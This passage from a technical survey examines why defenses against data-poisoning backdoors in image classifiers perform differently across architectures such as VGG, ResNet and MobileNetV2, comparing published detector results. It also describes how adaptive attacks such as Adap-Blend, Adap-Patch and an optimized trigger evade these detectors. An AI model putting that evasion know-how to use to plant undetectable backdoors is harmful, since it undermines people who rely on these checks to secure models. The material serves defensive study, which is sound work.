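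Tran and colleagues also merged cats and dogs into one "pets" class to raise the clean variance, and Spectral Signatures still removed every poisoned image from that class. Clean variance could therefore explain the failures on other networks only if it were much larger relative to the gap than it was in this ResNet.

### How a score falls below 50%

A wrong top direction should make the detector useless. It can even make the detector rank poisoned images as less suspicious than clean ones, if the poisoned images form a tight group near the middle of that direction.

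Suppose that the top direction is the one in which real airplanes have a variance of 4, or a standard deviation of 2. The poisoned images all respond to the same grid, so they might differ much less from each other, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If both groups center on the class average in this direction, most poisoned images have tiny squared projections and many airplanes have large ones. For bell-shaped distributions, the AUROC is

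$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{0.5}{2}\right) \approx 15.6\%$$

Spectral Signatures scored 21.4% against BadNets on VGG-16. By the same formula, that score would require the poisoned images to be about a third as spread out as the clean ones. This is plausible, but Huang and colleagues don't report the spread.

If this account is right, scores should tend toward extremes, because the top direction usually either points to the poison or doesn't. The results largely fit. Of the 55 Spectral Signatures scores on CIFAR-10, 17 are above 90% and 27 are below 50%. Of the 11 in between, none come from ResNet-18 or GoogLeNet, and 10 come from MobileNetV2 and PreActResNet-101, where the top direction may be a mixture.

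Huang and colleagues instead attribute Spectral Signatures' low average to the method not knowing which class the attacker targeted. It scores the images in each class along that class's own top direction, but the AUROC compares the poisoned images with clean images from all ten classes. Clean images from a class with a large spread can therefore score higher than the poisoned ones. This probably lowers the AUROC, but the defender doesn't know the target class on ResNet-18 either, and the method works there. Not knowing the target class could explain the difference between networks only if the spreads of the clean classes also differed from network to network.

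Even the right direction can give a useless ranking if the attacker poisons too many images. When e is 1/2, the clean and poisoned averages are equally far from the class average, on opposite sides. Squaring removes the sign, so if both groups are equally spread out, the AUROC is 50% however far apart the averages are. In the example with e = 1/3, the averages are 1 and 2 away from the class average, and the AUROC within the class is about 84%.

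At the 10% poisoning rate that Yuan and colleagues used in most attacks, e is near 1/2. Still, almost all the images that Spectral Signatures flagged in the Blend attack on PreActResNet-18 were poisoned, so the two groups can't have been mirror images of each other. The method found at most about 30% of the poisoned images in that study because it flagged too few images. Its true and false positive rates imply that it flagged about 1,420 in each of the BadNets, Blend and LF attacks, so it could have found no more than about 28% of the 5,000 poisoned images, however well it ranked them.

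### Activation Clustering

Activation Clustering also handles one class at a time. It compresses the hidden features to a few dimensions, then splits the images into two groups with 2-means, an algorithm that alternates between assigning each image to the nearer of two centers and moving each center to the average of its group. Finally, it decides whether one of the groups is poisoned.

The algorithm searches for the split with the least variance within groups, which is also the split with the most variance between them. Separating poisoned from clean images gives a between-group variance of e(1 − e)|D|², the term from the covariance formula. If the clean images follow a bell curve along some direction, splitting them at the middle gives a between-group variance of only 2/π, or about 64%, of the variance along that direction.

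As a result, clustering can tolerate somewhat more clean variation than Spectral Signatures. In the airplane example, if the largest clean variance is 3, Spectral Signatures picks the clean direction, because 3 exceeds 2.5. But splitting the data in half along that direction gives a between-group variance of only 1.9, compared with 2.0 for separating out the poison, so the best split is still the correct one. The two methods can therefore disagree about the same features, though only within a narrow range of clean variance. A compression step that rescales the dimensions, as independent component analysis does, would change these numbers.

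Results also differ because researchers do the final step in different ways. One common rule is based on cluster size. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) remove a cluster if it contains less than 35% of the class. The 2,500 poisoned images in the airplane example make up 33%, just below the limit. If there were more than about 2,690, the rule would keep them even if the clustering were perfect.

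The tests by Yuan and colleagues suggest that the size of the cluster matters a lot. On PreActResNet-18, Activation Clustering found no poison when BadNets, Blend or LF had a single target class. When the researchers spread the same 5,000 poisoned images over five target classes, poison made up only about a sixth of each class, and Activation Clustering found 97% of it for BadNets, 80% for Blend and nearly 100% for LF. The architecture was the same in both cases, so its features can't have been the main obstacle to detecting the single-target attacks.

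Huang and colleagues use silhouette scores instead of cluster size. An image's silhouette compares a, its average distance to images in its own cluster, with b, its average distance to images in the other cluster:

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A silhouette near 1 means that an image fits its own cluster much better than the other one, but it doesn't show whether that cluster is poisoned. Clean images in the target class can also have high silhouettes if the class splits into two well-separated clusters, and so can images in a clean class that happens to form two groups. Poisoned images rank highest if they form the tightest cluster, with a very small a.

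Such a tight cluster helps Activation Clustering, but it can lower the Spectral Signatures score if the top direction is wrong. That could be why GoogLeNet has good clustering scores and poor spectral scores against BadNets. PreActResNet-101 has the opposite pattern, possibly because its poisoned images are far from the class average but widely scattered, which would give them large projections and low silhouettes. Both explanations are guesses based on how the methods work, and plotting the two networks' features could quickly disprove them.

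### SCAn, Beatrix and rescaled features

SCAn assumes that ordinary variation within a class follows the same pattern in every class. It estimates this variation from known clean images, then tests whether two group averages fit a class much better than one. In effect, it measures the gap between the two averages relative to the normal variation in that direction. In the airplane example, this ratio is 9/0.5 = 18, whether the clean variance in some other direction is 1 or 4. SCAn should therefore find the poison in both cases, whereas Spectral Signatures finds it in only one.

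SCAn looks for classes that stand out from the rest, and when Yuan and colleagues poisoned five of the ten classes, it detected nothing. Its covariance matrix is also harder to estimate when there are more features. The matrix has about 131,000 distinct entries for VGG-16's 512 features and about 820,000 for MobileNetV2's 1,280. Qi and colleagues found that SCAn hadn't finished on MobileNetV2 after two hours, so they compressed the features to the 128 dimensions with the most variance. This could discard a gap that lies in a low-variance direction, which is the kind SCAn is supposed to be good at finding. It also means that a comparison between VGG-16 and MobileNetV2 involves two versions of the detector as well as two networks.

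Beatrix can detect poison even when clean and poisoned images have the same average features. Suppose half of the clean images activate only feature A and the other half only feature B, while half of the poisoned images activate both and half activate neither. Each feature then has the same average and variance in both groups, but the product of A and B is always 0 for clean images and 1 for half of the poisoned ones. Beatrix computes such products in Gram matrices and compares them with those of known clean images. With 512 channels there are again about 131,000 distinct products, and Yuan and colleagues gave each detector only ten clean images per class. Noise from estimating so many products with so few images might contribute to Beatrix's erratic scores, although nobody has tested this.

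SPECTRE, a later variant of Spectral Signatures, provides the best available test of the variance explanation. It estimates the clean covariance and rescales the features so that clean images vary about equally in every direction. In the airplane example, this would shrink the clean variance of 4 down to 1 and raise the total along the gap from 2.5 to 5. Qi and colleagues tested SPECTRE and three other detectors on a ResNet-20, a narrow network with 64 hidden features, trained on CIFAR-10. Each attack used 150 poisoned images labeled as the target class. The table shows the percentage of these images that each method removed, averaged over three training runs. ISSBA uses an invisible trigger that differs from image to image. Adap-Patch, like Adap-Blend, is designed to make poisoned and clean features similar.

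| Attack | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets | 98.0 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 100.0 |
| Blend | 53.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 96.4 |
| ISSBA | 63.5 | 0.0 | 91.8 | 100.0 |
| Dynamic | 87.8 | 30.6 | 62.9 | 99.8 |
| CL | 94.4 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 100.0 |
| TaCT | 62.9 | 33.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Adap-Blend | 13.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.9 |
| Adap-Patch | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

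Activation Clustering and SCAn found none of the images poisoned by the Blend attack, and Spectral Signatures found about half. SPECTRE found 96%, so the hidden features did contain enough information to identify the poisoned images. Rescaling probably explains much of the difference, although SPECTRE also replaces the squared projection with another score.

On traffic signs, however, SPECTRE removed none of the poisoned images in the Blend, Dynamic and TaCT attacks, while Spectral Signatures removed 71% to 98%. SPECTRE only removes images from the class it ranks as most suspicious, so it probably picked the wrong class.

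Qi and colleagues also doubled the number of poisoned images to 300, which nearly doubles e(1 − e). Activation Clustering rose from 0% to 85% for Blend and from 31% to 96% for Dynamic, which is consistent with the formula. But it still found nothing for ISSBA, and Spectral Signatures fell from 64% to 19% on that attack. More poison can change the features the network learns, so D may change as e increases.

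### The choice of layer

Most of these detectors use the last hidden features, which can make poisoned images harder to separate from clean ones. The network has to give both the same label, and by the last layer it may already have brought their features close together.

Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li (2023), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis*, measured this on ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2. At each layer, they averaged the features of clean images from the target class and compared other images' features with this average using cosine similarity. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. In the second half of the network, the features of clean images moved toward the average first, and those of poisoned images followed in later layers, once the trigger took effect. The difference between the two groups was largest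 at a layer between these points, which Jebreel and colleagues call the critical layer.

A defender can't find the critical layer directly without knowing which images are poisoned. The paper's method estimates it from clean images alone. It finds the layer where their similarity to the average rises most, then uses that layer and the two before it. These three layers included the critical layer in every case except WaNet on MobileNetV2.

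Changing the layer had a very large effect on existing detectors. The table shows true positive rate / false positive rate (%) for BadNets on MobileNetV2, trained on traffic signs:

| Detector | Last hidden features | Selected layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activation Clustering | 0.3 / 8.8 | 96.3 / 7.7 |
| SCAn | 46.1 / 2.6 | 86.2 / 2.0 |
| Jebreel and colleagues' cosine method | 1.3 / 4.9 | 100.0 / 6.2 |

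This is much stronger evidence than a comparison between two architectures, because only the layer changes. A fixed rule such as "use the last features" may suit one network but not another, and a benchmark would then show a difference between architectures that a better choice of layer could reduce.

But the last layer sometimes works well. Huang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 99.4% for Activation Clustering with the last hidden features, on the same dataset, network and type of attack. They scored training images by their silhouette scores, while Jebreel and colleagues aimed to filter new images, so differences in task and implementation may matter as much as the network.

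In ResNet-18, a layer can also suit one detector but not another. Against WaNet on CIFAR-10, the cosine method detected 98% of poisoned images at the eighth of ten layers, 60% at the ninth and none at the tenth. Activation Clustering and SCAn, which used the last hidden features, each detected about 99%, although Activation Clustering also flagged 32% of clean images. Those features therefore still differed between poisoned and clean images in a way that the cosine method missed.

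The measure of distance can have a similar effect. When Jebreel and colleagues replaced cosine similarity with Euclidean distance against an attack with image-specific triggers, the true positive rate fell from 99% to 53% at their usual threshold. Spectral Signatures and 2-means also depend on the lengths of feature vectors, so a network that changes those lengths can affect their results even if the directions stay the same.

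"Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks" (Tran et al.) reports that many of the later layers worked, and uses the second-to-last residual block because that choice removed the most poisoned images on average. A test that applies the method to the last features of five networks therefore does not quite reproduce the original setup.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Universal Post-Training Reverse-Engineering Defense Against Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that VGG may be more sensitive to the choice of layer because it has fewer and wider layers than a comparable ResNet. Their model detector, CEPA, searches an internal layer for a shift shared by many images when a small change sends them to the target class. If the layer is too early, the backdoor has not yet formed a clear shift, and if it is too late, the signal for the target class masks the shift. On VGG-16, CEPA's anomaly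 score for a BadNets model was 28.4 at layer 5 but only 0.5 at layer 10, where the usual threshold is 2. On ResNet-18, it detected BadNets at both layers tested, with scores of 27.5 and 9.1.

This is weak evidence about VGG in general. Li and colleagues tested only two layers per network, and they used CIFAR-100 for VGG-16 but CIFAR-10 for ResNet-18. ResNet-18 also had a bad layer for the attack that uses a faint chessboard pattern, with a score of 7.5 at layer 5 and 0.2 at layer 13. CEPA inspects whole models, so these results can't show that Spectral Signatures would work on VGG-16 if it used a different layer.

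### Backdoors that leave little to find

These detectors assume that poisoned and clean images of the target class form separate groups in the hidden features, which Qi and colleagues call the latent separability assumption. A backdoor doesn't guarantee this separation, because the attack works as long as the final layer gives both groups the same label.

The Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch attacks were designed to show this. Some triggered images keep their correct labels, so the network can't rely on the trigger alone and has to combine it with the rest of the image. The trigger also varies between training images, which makes the poisoned images less likely to form one compact group. In the ResNet-20 experiments, the average silhouette of the target class was between 0.26 and 0.47 for the six ordinary attacks, but only about 0.1 for these two. All four detectors in the table above missed most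 of their poisoned images, and the ASR was 76.5% for Adap-Blend and 97.5% for Adap-Patch.

The attacks reduce the separation but don't remove it. When Qi and colleagues used the true labels to find the best linear boundary, the two groups still differed somewhat. The attacks also became easier to detect with around 1,000 mislabeled images.

How much separation remains seems to depend on the architecture. Spectral Signatures removed 13% of the Adap-Blend images on ResNet-20, 59% on VGG-16 and only 3% on MobileNetV2. The attack success rate was between 72% and 77% on all three, so differences in backdoor strength probably don't explain the gap. Activation Clustering, SCAn and SPECTRE removed almost none of the images on any of the three networks.

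Attacks without this design can also be hard to separate. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, CTRL, a clean-label attack from research on self-supervised learning, had an ASR of 99% on PreActResNet-18. Activation Clustering, Beatrix and SCAn found none of its poisoned images, and Spectral Signatures found 0.4%. A plot of the features showed poisoned and clean images mixed together. STRIP, which uses predictions instead of features, found 99.8% of the poisoned images.

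A detector can fail even when poisoned and clean images are separated. Yuan and colleagues also calculated the silhouette score between the two groups at every convolutional layer of PreActResNet-18. WaNet scored 0.54 at its best layer, the highest of the eight attacks they measured. Yet Spectral Signatures and Beatrix each found less than 1% of the WaNet images, while SCAn found 87%. The first two methods therefore either used the wrong layer or scored it badly.

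### Do simple differences between the networks explain the scores?

If one property of a network determined how well these detectors work, networks that share it should have similar scores. The table groups the five networks from Huang and colleagues by some of their properties and gives each group's range of average AUROC (%) on CIFAR-10. The widths and pooling steps are those of the common CIFAR versions described earlier.

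| Shared property | Networks | Activation Clustering | Spectral Signatures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 512 hidden features, fewer than 20 convolutions | VGG-16, ResNet-18 | 57 to 95 | 35 to 92 |
| Skip connections | ResNet-18, MobileNetV2, PreActResNet-101 | 70 to 95 | 51 to 92 |
| No skip connections | VGG-16, GoogLeNet | 57 to 94 | 35 to 64 |
| Average pooling before the last layer | All except VGG-16 | 70 to 95 | 51 to 92 |

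None of these properties is enough to explain the scores. Width gives the number of directions in which features can vary, but the detectors depend on how much the features vary in each direction. Detection also didn't rise or fall steadily with width in Qi and colleagues' results. Spectral Signatures found the most Adap-Blend images on the network with 512 features, and fewer on those with 64 and 1,280.

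Skip connections might still affect how a network learns a backdoor, but Activation Clustering doesn't need them, since it averages 94% on GoogLeNet. The table can't rule out that skip connections or average pooling help Spectral Signatures in combination with something else. A benefit from average pooling would at least be consistent with VGG-16 having the lowest average for both detectors.

Clean accuracy doesn't explain the variation either. The two networks with the best clustering scores are GoogLeNet, the most accurate at about 93%, and ResNet-18, which at about 88% is less accurate than VGG-16. If more accurate networks packed each class more tightly, leaving less clean variance to obscure the poisoned samples, we would expect VGG-16 to score better than ResNet-18.

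Spectral Signatures has worked well on VGG in other experiments. Tran and colleagues tested it on a VGG with 18 different backdoors, each with 500 poisoned images, and it never left more than 23 of them in the data. Qi and colleagues found that it worked far better on VGG-16 than on MobileNetV2, the reverse of the order in the study by Huang and colleagues. These experiments used different triggers, numbers of poisoned images and measures of success. If the VGG design alone defeated the method, it should have done so in all of them.

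The best-supported causes were found in experiments that kept the network fixed. Changing the layer can move Activation Clustering from almost 0% to 96%, and spreading the poison over more classes can have a similar effect. The SPECTRE results make it likely that clean variance keeps Spectral Signatures from detecting poison on at least one ResNet. These findings don't prove that the same causes produced the differences between Huang and colleagues' five networks. In particular, the idea that clean variance exceeds the gap on VGG-16 but not on ResNet-18 is inferred from the formula and the pattern of scores.

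Researchers could test that idea without new attacks or detectors. If they know which images are poisoned, they could calculate e(1 − e)|D|² and the largest clean variance at several layers of each backdoored network, then check which is larger. Tran and colleagues published enough numbers to do this for two classes on one small ResNet. None of the studies that compare architectures reports these figures.

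## Why do detectors that use predictions vary less?

Prediction-based detectors seem to vary less across architectures for two reasons. First, a network's outputs have the same format and meaning whatever its layout. Second, most of these detectors compare an image with altered copies of itself, so their results depend less on how the other images in its class are spread out. The second reason probably explains more of the difference. Both reasons have clear exceptions, and a detector can perform consistently across networks while being inaccurate on all of them.

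### STRIP

To score the frog with the grid in its corner, STRIP blends it with other photographs, one at a time, and runs each blend through the network. If the network gives class k the probability p<sub>nk</sub> for the nth of N blends, the score is the average entropy of the predictions:

$$H(x) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{k} p_{nk}\log_2 p_{nk}$$

Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. For a blend of a clean frog image and a ship image, the network might give "frog" and "ship" 50% each, an entropy of 1 bit. If the picture contains the grid, the network might still give "airplane" 97% and one other class 3%, an entropy of 0.19 bits. Low entropy on a blended image is therefore a sign that the input may contain a backdoor trigger.

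STRIP normally takes the other photographs from a small clean set. Huang and colleagues assumed the defender has no such set, so they used the poisoned training data instead, which made little difference.

STRIP assumes that the trigger survives blending and still outweighs everything else in the picture. This is reasonable for a patch, which stays in its corner at reduced contrast, but less so for a style filter, which changes the image's own colors or textures. Blending with an unfiltered photograph dilutes that change, whatever the network's architecture. Against DFST, Nashville and Smooth, STRIP's AUROC averages only 58%, 52% and 59%, and it doesn't get much above 70% on any network.

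### Cognitive Distillation

To find the smallest part of an image that preserves the network's output, Cognitive Distillation gives each pixel a mask value between 0 (remove) and 1 (keep), and adjusts the mask m to minimize

$$\lVert f(x) - f(x_{cp})\rVert_1 + \alpha\lVert m\rVert_1 + \beta\,TV(m), \qquad x_{cp} = x \odot m + (1-m)\odot\delta$$

Here f(x) is the network's output for the original image, and x<sub>cp</sub> is the masked image, in which a random color δ replaces whatever the mask removes. The three terms do different jobs:

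- The first adds up the differences between the two outputs, so it penalizes a mask that removes something the network needs.
- The second adds up the mask values, so it penalizes keeping pixels. The weight α sets how much change in the output is acceptable in exchange for a smaller mask.
- The third is the total variation, which penalizes differences between neighboring mask values and makes the mask smoother.

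The color δ that fills the removed areas changes at every step of the optimization. When Huang and colleagues filled these areas with black instead, removing the black pixels of the BadNets grid didn't change the image, so the mask kept only the white ones.

The suspicion score depends on the sum of the mask values, and a smaller sum is more suspicious. The mask usually has to keep much of a clean frog to reproduce the output, but for the triggered frog, keeping the grid may be enough. Masks were also small for triggers that cover the whole image, which fits the earlier finding that a network can learn a backdoor from part of such a trigger.

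This method assumes that a few pixels of the trigger produce nearly the same output even against a flat, randomly colored background. An attacker can break the assumption with a larger trigger, but in tests on ResNet-18, the patch had to be about as large as the main object to evade detection. The method is also slow. It takes 100 optimization steps per image, so screening CIFAR-10 takes 100 passes through the training set, compared with 60 to train the network.

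### ABL's isolation step

ABL is a defense that isolates suspicious images and then uses them to remove the backdoor. The isolation step records each training image's loss, −log p(y|x), where y is the label in the dataset, and flags the images with the lowest loss early in training. Huang and colleagues averaged the loss over the first 20 epochs.

Suppose that after a few epochs the network gives the triggered frog a 90% probability of being an airplane, but gives a real airplane only 40%. The frog's loss is 0.11 and the airplane's is 0.92, so the frog looks more suspicious.

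ABL assumes that networks learn triggers quickly during training, whereas STRIP and Cognitive Distillation make assumptions about the finished network. Architecture can therefore affect ABL's results in another way, since networks can differ in how quickly they learn a trigger. ABL also can't screen new images after training, because they have no training history.

### Outputs are comparable, but features are not

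Every CIFAR-10 classifier produces ten probabilities that sum to 1, and the fifth is for the same class in VGG-16 as in GoogLeNet, whereas hidden features have no such shared meaning across architectures. A successful attack also constrains these probabilities, since the target class, such as "airplane", must have the highest probability for most triggered images.

If we multiply a trained network's seventh hidden feature by ten and divide the final layer's weights on that feature by ten, every logit stays the same, so the network makes the same predictions. But the feature's variance grows 100-fold. If real airplanes had a variance of 0.1 in that feature, they now have a variance of 10. This is larger than the variance of 2.5 along the direction that separated the poison in the earlier airplane example, so Spectral Signatures would now pick the wrong direction.

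STRIP and the logit version of Cognitive Distillation, CD-L, would give identical scores for both versions of the network. ABL would too, if the outputs matched throughout the early epochs. The feature version, CD-F, could give different scores, because changes in the seventh feature now count for ten times as much.

Detectors that use predictions can still perform differently on two real architectures with an ASR of 100%. Both architectures classify ordinary photographs with a trigger added the same way, but they may classify the blends of two photographs that STRIP uses differently, or the few pixels on a flat background that Cognitive Distillation uses. ABL relies on a half-trained network, whose behavior is hard to infer from the final ASR.

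### Where outputs still depend on the architecture

Cognitive Distillation has the clearest failures. Against BadNets on PreActResNet-101, CD-L has an AUROC of 74.1% but an AUPRC of only 12.8%, compared with an AUPRC of at least 97% on VGG-16, ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2. STRIP has an AUROC of 98.7% on the same model, so the model's predictions contain enough information to find the poisoned images.

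CD-L also scores only 73.7% against Blend on GoogLeNet, where STRIP scores 88.9% and Activation Clustering scores 95.0%. In both cases, CD-L fails because of how it interacts with that particular network, so its low score isn't evidence that the backdoor is well hidden.

One possible cause is the weight α, which Huang and colleagues kept the same for every architecture on CIFAR-10. Larger logits increase the first term of the objective, which changes the balance between matching the output and shrinking the mask. They found that detection was stable for α between 0.005 and 0.05, but they averaged those results over the networks, so one network could need a different value without this showing in the averages.

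On PreActResNet-101, ABL's AUROC against WaNet is 37.7%, which means poisoned images tend to have a higher early loss than clean ones, the opposite of what ABL assumes. Even its best AUROC against WaNet, 71.0% on MobileNetV2, is of little use to a defender, because the AUPRC is between 3.6% and 8.2% on all five networks and random guessing would give about 5%.

The exception for STRIP is the traffic-sign dataset GTSRB, where its AUROC against BadNets falls below 50% on PreActResNet-101 and GoogLeNet. On those two networks, blends containing the trigger tended to produce less certain predictions than blends without it, even though the attack worked every time on unblended test images.

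STRIP's results also depend heavily on the experimental setup. *BaDExpert* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2023) tested STRIP on ResNet-18 with several of the same attacks. The table compares STRIP's AUROC (%) in that paper and in Huang and colleagues' study, both measured on new test images. The last column shows the gap between the best and worst of the five networks in Huang and colleagues' study.

| Attack | ResNet-18, Huang and colleagues | ResNet-18, Xie and colleagues | Gap across five networks |
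| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets | 98.6 | 99.1 | 5.1 |
| CL | 97.0 | 84.7 | 4.6 |
| Trojan | 92.5 | 72.1 | 5.0 |
| WaNet | 83.6 | 49.8 | 17.3 |
| Dynamic | 82.7 | 85.2 | 20.7 |
| Blend | 78.0 | 47.1 | 15.8 |
| SIG | 69.5 | 40.3 | 22.4 |

For five of the seven attacks, STRIP's score differs more between studies than between networks. Xie and colleagues added noise and other random changes to the test images, and mostly kept the settings from the original attack papers. Huang and colleagues used a stronger version of WaNet, which probably explains part of the difference between studies. STRIP may therefore be steady across architectures only when the trigger and the test images stay the same.

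### The two versions of Cognitive Distillation

CD-L and CD-F differ mainly in whether the mask has to preserve the logits or the hidden features, so comparing them partly tests whether using outputs makes a detector vary less across architectures. If the shared format of the outputs matters, CD-L's scores should vary less than CD-F's.

Detectors that use predictions do vary less, though not by much. The gap between the best and worst network is smaller for CD-L than for CD-F on 10 of the 11 attacks, and averages 13 points compared with 18. The exception is Blend, where CD-L's poor result on GoogLeNet widens its gap to 26 points, compared with 13 for CD-F.

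Spectral Signatures uses the same hidden features as CD-F but has an average gap of 64 points, so the difference between these two detectors is far larger. Most of the improvement therefore doesn't come from using the outputs. CD-F compares the triggered frog only with its own masked copy, so it isn't affected if real airplanes vary a lot in some other direction, but that variation can cause errors in Spectral Signatures.

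CD-F's task is also harder than CD-L's. In ResNet-18, the ten logits are weighted sums of 512 features, so the features can change in at least 502 independent directions without affecting any logit. To keep the features the same, a mask may have to preserve details of the frog that have no effect on the prediction "airplane". This makes the masks of poisoned images larger and harder to tell from those of clean images, which could be why CD-F has a lower average than CD-L on all five networks.

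The test is only partial because the two versions also use different values of α (0.01 for logits and 0.001 for features). CD-L's scores are also closer to 100%, which leaves them less room to vary.

### BaDExpert

BaDExpert uses a similar idea but alters the network instead of the image. Xie and colleagues compare a suspect network's predictions with those of two altered copies.

The first copy, the "backdoor expert", is trained briefly at a low learning rate on a small set of clean images, each deliberately given the wrong label, usually that of the next class. It soon loses its ability to classify ordinary images but still responds to the trigger. The second copy is trained on the same images with correct labels, which preserves its normal accuracy and tends to weaken the backdoor.

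If the original network predicts class ŷ for an image, the score is

$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{p_{\text{second copy}}(\hat{y}\mid x)}{p_{\text{expert}}(\hat{y}\mid x)}$$

and a low score is suspicious. For the triggered frog, the original predicts "airplane". The expert might give that class 90% and the second copy 30%, for a score of 0.33. For a clean frog, the original predicts "frog", the expert might give it 5% and the second copy 95%, and the score is 19.

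The method assumes that brief training on wrong labels destroys normal classification before it destroys the backdoor. Unlike STRIP, it needs access to the weights. The main experiments used about 2,000 clean images, and with only 200, its AUROC against Blend fell to about 90%.

On CIFAR-10, BaDExpert's average AUROC is 98.3% on VGG-16 and 98.5% on MobileNetV2. Its lowest score for any attack is 96.7% on VGG-16 and 97.6% on MobileNetV2. These averages cover eight attacks, compared with 12 on ResNet-18, because Xie and colleagues left out four that were ineffective on the other architectures: ISSBA, BPP, TrojanNN and SRA, which replaces part of the network's weights directly.

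On ResNet-18, the average over the same eight attacks is 99.5%, so the drop on the other two networks is about one point. But ISSBA had the lowest score on ResNet-18, at 96.1%, so leaving it out may slightly inflate the averages for the other two. The comparison also doesn't include STRIP or any other detector on VGG-16 and MobileNetV2, so it shows that BaDExpert works well on both, but not that other detectors would have performed poorly against these backdoors.

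BaDExpert did better on these networks than against an attacker who knew how it worked. When Xie and colleagues optimized a trigger to produce a weak response from the expert, its AUROC fell to 87.0%.

### Detectors that do not use the trained network

The Frequency detector is the simplest example of a detector that the victim's architecture can't affect. It computes an image's frequencies with a discrete cosine transform, which describes the image as a sum of wave patterns. Huang and colleagues trained its separate classifier on traffic signs, then used it on CIFAR-10.

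Its AUROC on the training images averages 84.6% over all 11 attacks, but still depends heavily on the attack, ranging from 51.3% against Smooth to 98.9% against CL. Smooth is hard to detect because it hides the unusual frequencies that the classifier relies on.

CD-L varies more than the Frequency detector or STRIP, but its lowest average on any of the five networks, 90.3%, is higher than the Frequency detector's constant 84.6% and STRIP's best average, 81.3%. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect would therefore do better on average with CD-L on every network.

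*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* checks labels with CLIP, a public model trained on images and their captions. CLIP can classify an image by comparing it with the names of the classes, and the defense uses the resulting probabilities to score each label as −log p(y|x). If CLIP gives a frog labeled "airplane" a 1% chance of being an airplane, the label scores 4.6, while the same label on a real airplane at 90% scores 0.1. A high score suggests a false label. Because the score comes from CLIP, it is the same whether the victim trains a VGG or a ResNet.

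The CLIP score can't reveal a clean-label attack, in which the poisoned images have correct labels. The defense therefore adds a second score, the suspect network's loss at epoch 5, and treats a low loss as suspicious, as ABL does. It flags an image if its CLIP score is in the highest 10% or its loss is in the lowest 10%. The set of flagged images can therefore depend on the architecture, even though the CLIP score does not. The rule flags at least 10% of the training set, so when 5% of the images are poisoned, at least half of the flagged images are clean.

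Testing each score alone shows how much the second score adds. The table gives the average ASR (%) remaining after the defense. Dynamic attacks, such as WaNet, use triggers that change from image to image, and clean-image attacks alter only the labels.

| Scores used | Classic | Dynamic | Clean-label | Clean-image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP only | 0.6 | 4.7 | 46.4 | 3.6 |
| Suspect network's loss only | 1.0 | 57.7 | 1.3 | 38.7 |
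| Both | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

Without the suspect network, the defense would avoid any effect of architecture on its flags but leave almost half of the clean-label attacks working.

Even if a detector flagged the same samples on two networks, the results could still differ, because the defense uses the flags to retrain the victim's network. With both scores, the average ASR after the defense was 0.4% on VGG-16 and 0.9% on MobileNetV2, while clean accuracy was 90.7% and 82.5%. Most of that accuracy gap existed before the defense, so it is weak evidence of a difference in detection.

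Using CLIP also makes the results depend on how accurately CLIP classifies the images. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, CLIP classified only 13.4% of images correctly, and the defense left the BPP attack with an ASR of 100%. Switching to a version of CLIP with an accuracy of 38.8% reduced the ASR to 2.6%.

*From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes PRISM, a newer defense that uses CLIP to check predictions on new images rather than training labels. PRISM compares CLIP's score for the class that the victim's network predicted with CLIP's highest score for any other class. If the predicted class scores unusually low in this comparison, PRISM uses CLIP's prediction instead. This reduced the average ASR to below 2% for every category of attack on MobileNetV2, VGG-16 and ViT-B/32, a vision transformer.

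Xu and colleagues call this independence from architecture structural because PRISM never uses the victim network's weights or hidden features, but it does use the network's predictions. If one network correctly labels a clean frog and another labels it "deer", PRISM may flag the image only for the second network. PRISM also sets its threshold for each class from earlier images that the network assigned to that class.

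ASR doesn't measure how many clean images PRISM flags. On CIFAR-10 with PreActResNet-18, PRISM flagged an average of 5.8% of the clean images that the network had classified correctly, and 19.6% under the clean-image attack GCB. The results for the other three architectures include only clean accuracy and ASR, so they don't show whether this false positive rate varies between networks.

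## Does the architecture change how the backdoor is learned?

Architecture affects how easily a network learns a backdoor, mainly when the attacker has poisoned few images. But no network is consistently the easiest to attack. VGG is the most vulnerable in some studies and one of the least vulnerable in others. People comparing detectors therefore can't assume that two networks trained on the same poisoned data have learned the same backdoor. One backdoor may be weaker, or both may be equally strong but work differently inside the networks.

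### The rankings disagree

Abad and colleagues trained 11,120 backdoored models in their study of trigger design. They adapted four pretrained networks (ResNet-152, VGG-19 with batch normalization, GoogLeNet and the older, shallower AlexNet) to handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. They poisoned 0.5% to 2% of the training images, mostly with a colored square whose sides were 4%, 6% or 8% as long as the image's.

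VGG usually learned the backdoor most readily, especially on CIFAR-10, and AlexNet least. VGG's lead was clearest at the lowest poisoning rate, and ResNet and GoogLeNet caught up as the rate rose. Small changes to the trigger could matter as much as the network. In one setting with 1% poisoning, enlarging the square trigger from 6% to 8% raised ResNet's attack success rate from 40% to more than 90%. Although AlexNet usually ranked last, it was the only network that learned the backdoor well when the trigger was a small black or white square in the middle of a CIFAR-10 image.

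Tran and colleagues found the opposite order for VGG and ResNet. With 250 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, about 0.5% of the training set, their small ResNet had an average ASR of 94% over 18 backdoors. On VGG, 250 images were often too few to install the backdoor, so they reported VGG results only for 500. With 500, the average ASR was nearly the same on both, at 97% on ResNet and 96% on VGG.

Pang, Zhang and colleagues also found VGG the least vulnerable, using *TROJANZOO*, their platform for testing attacks and defenses. ResNet-18 was the most vulnerable, followed by DenseNet-121, in which layers reuse the outputs of many earlier layers, and then VGG-13. The architecture had almost no effect on three of their eight attacks. Two of these optimize the backdoor more thoroughly, and the third adds its own trigger-recognizing module to the network.

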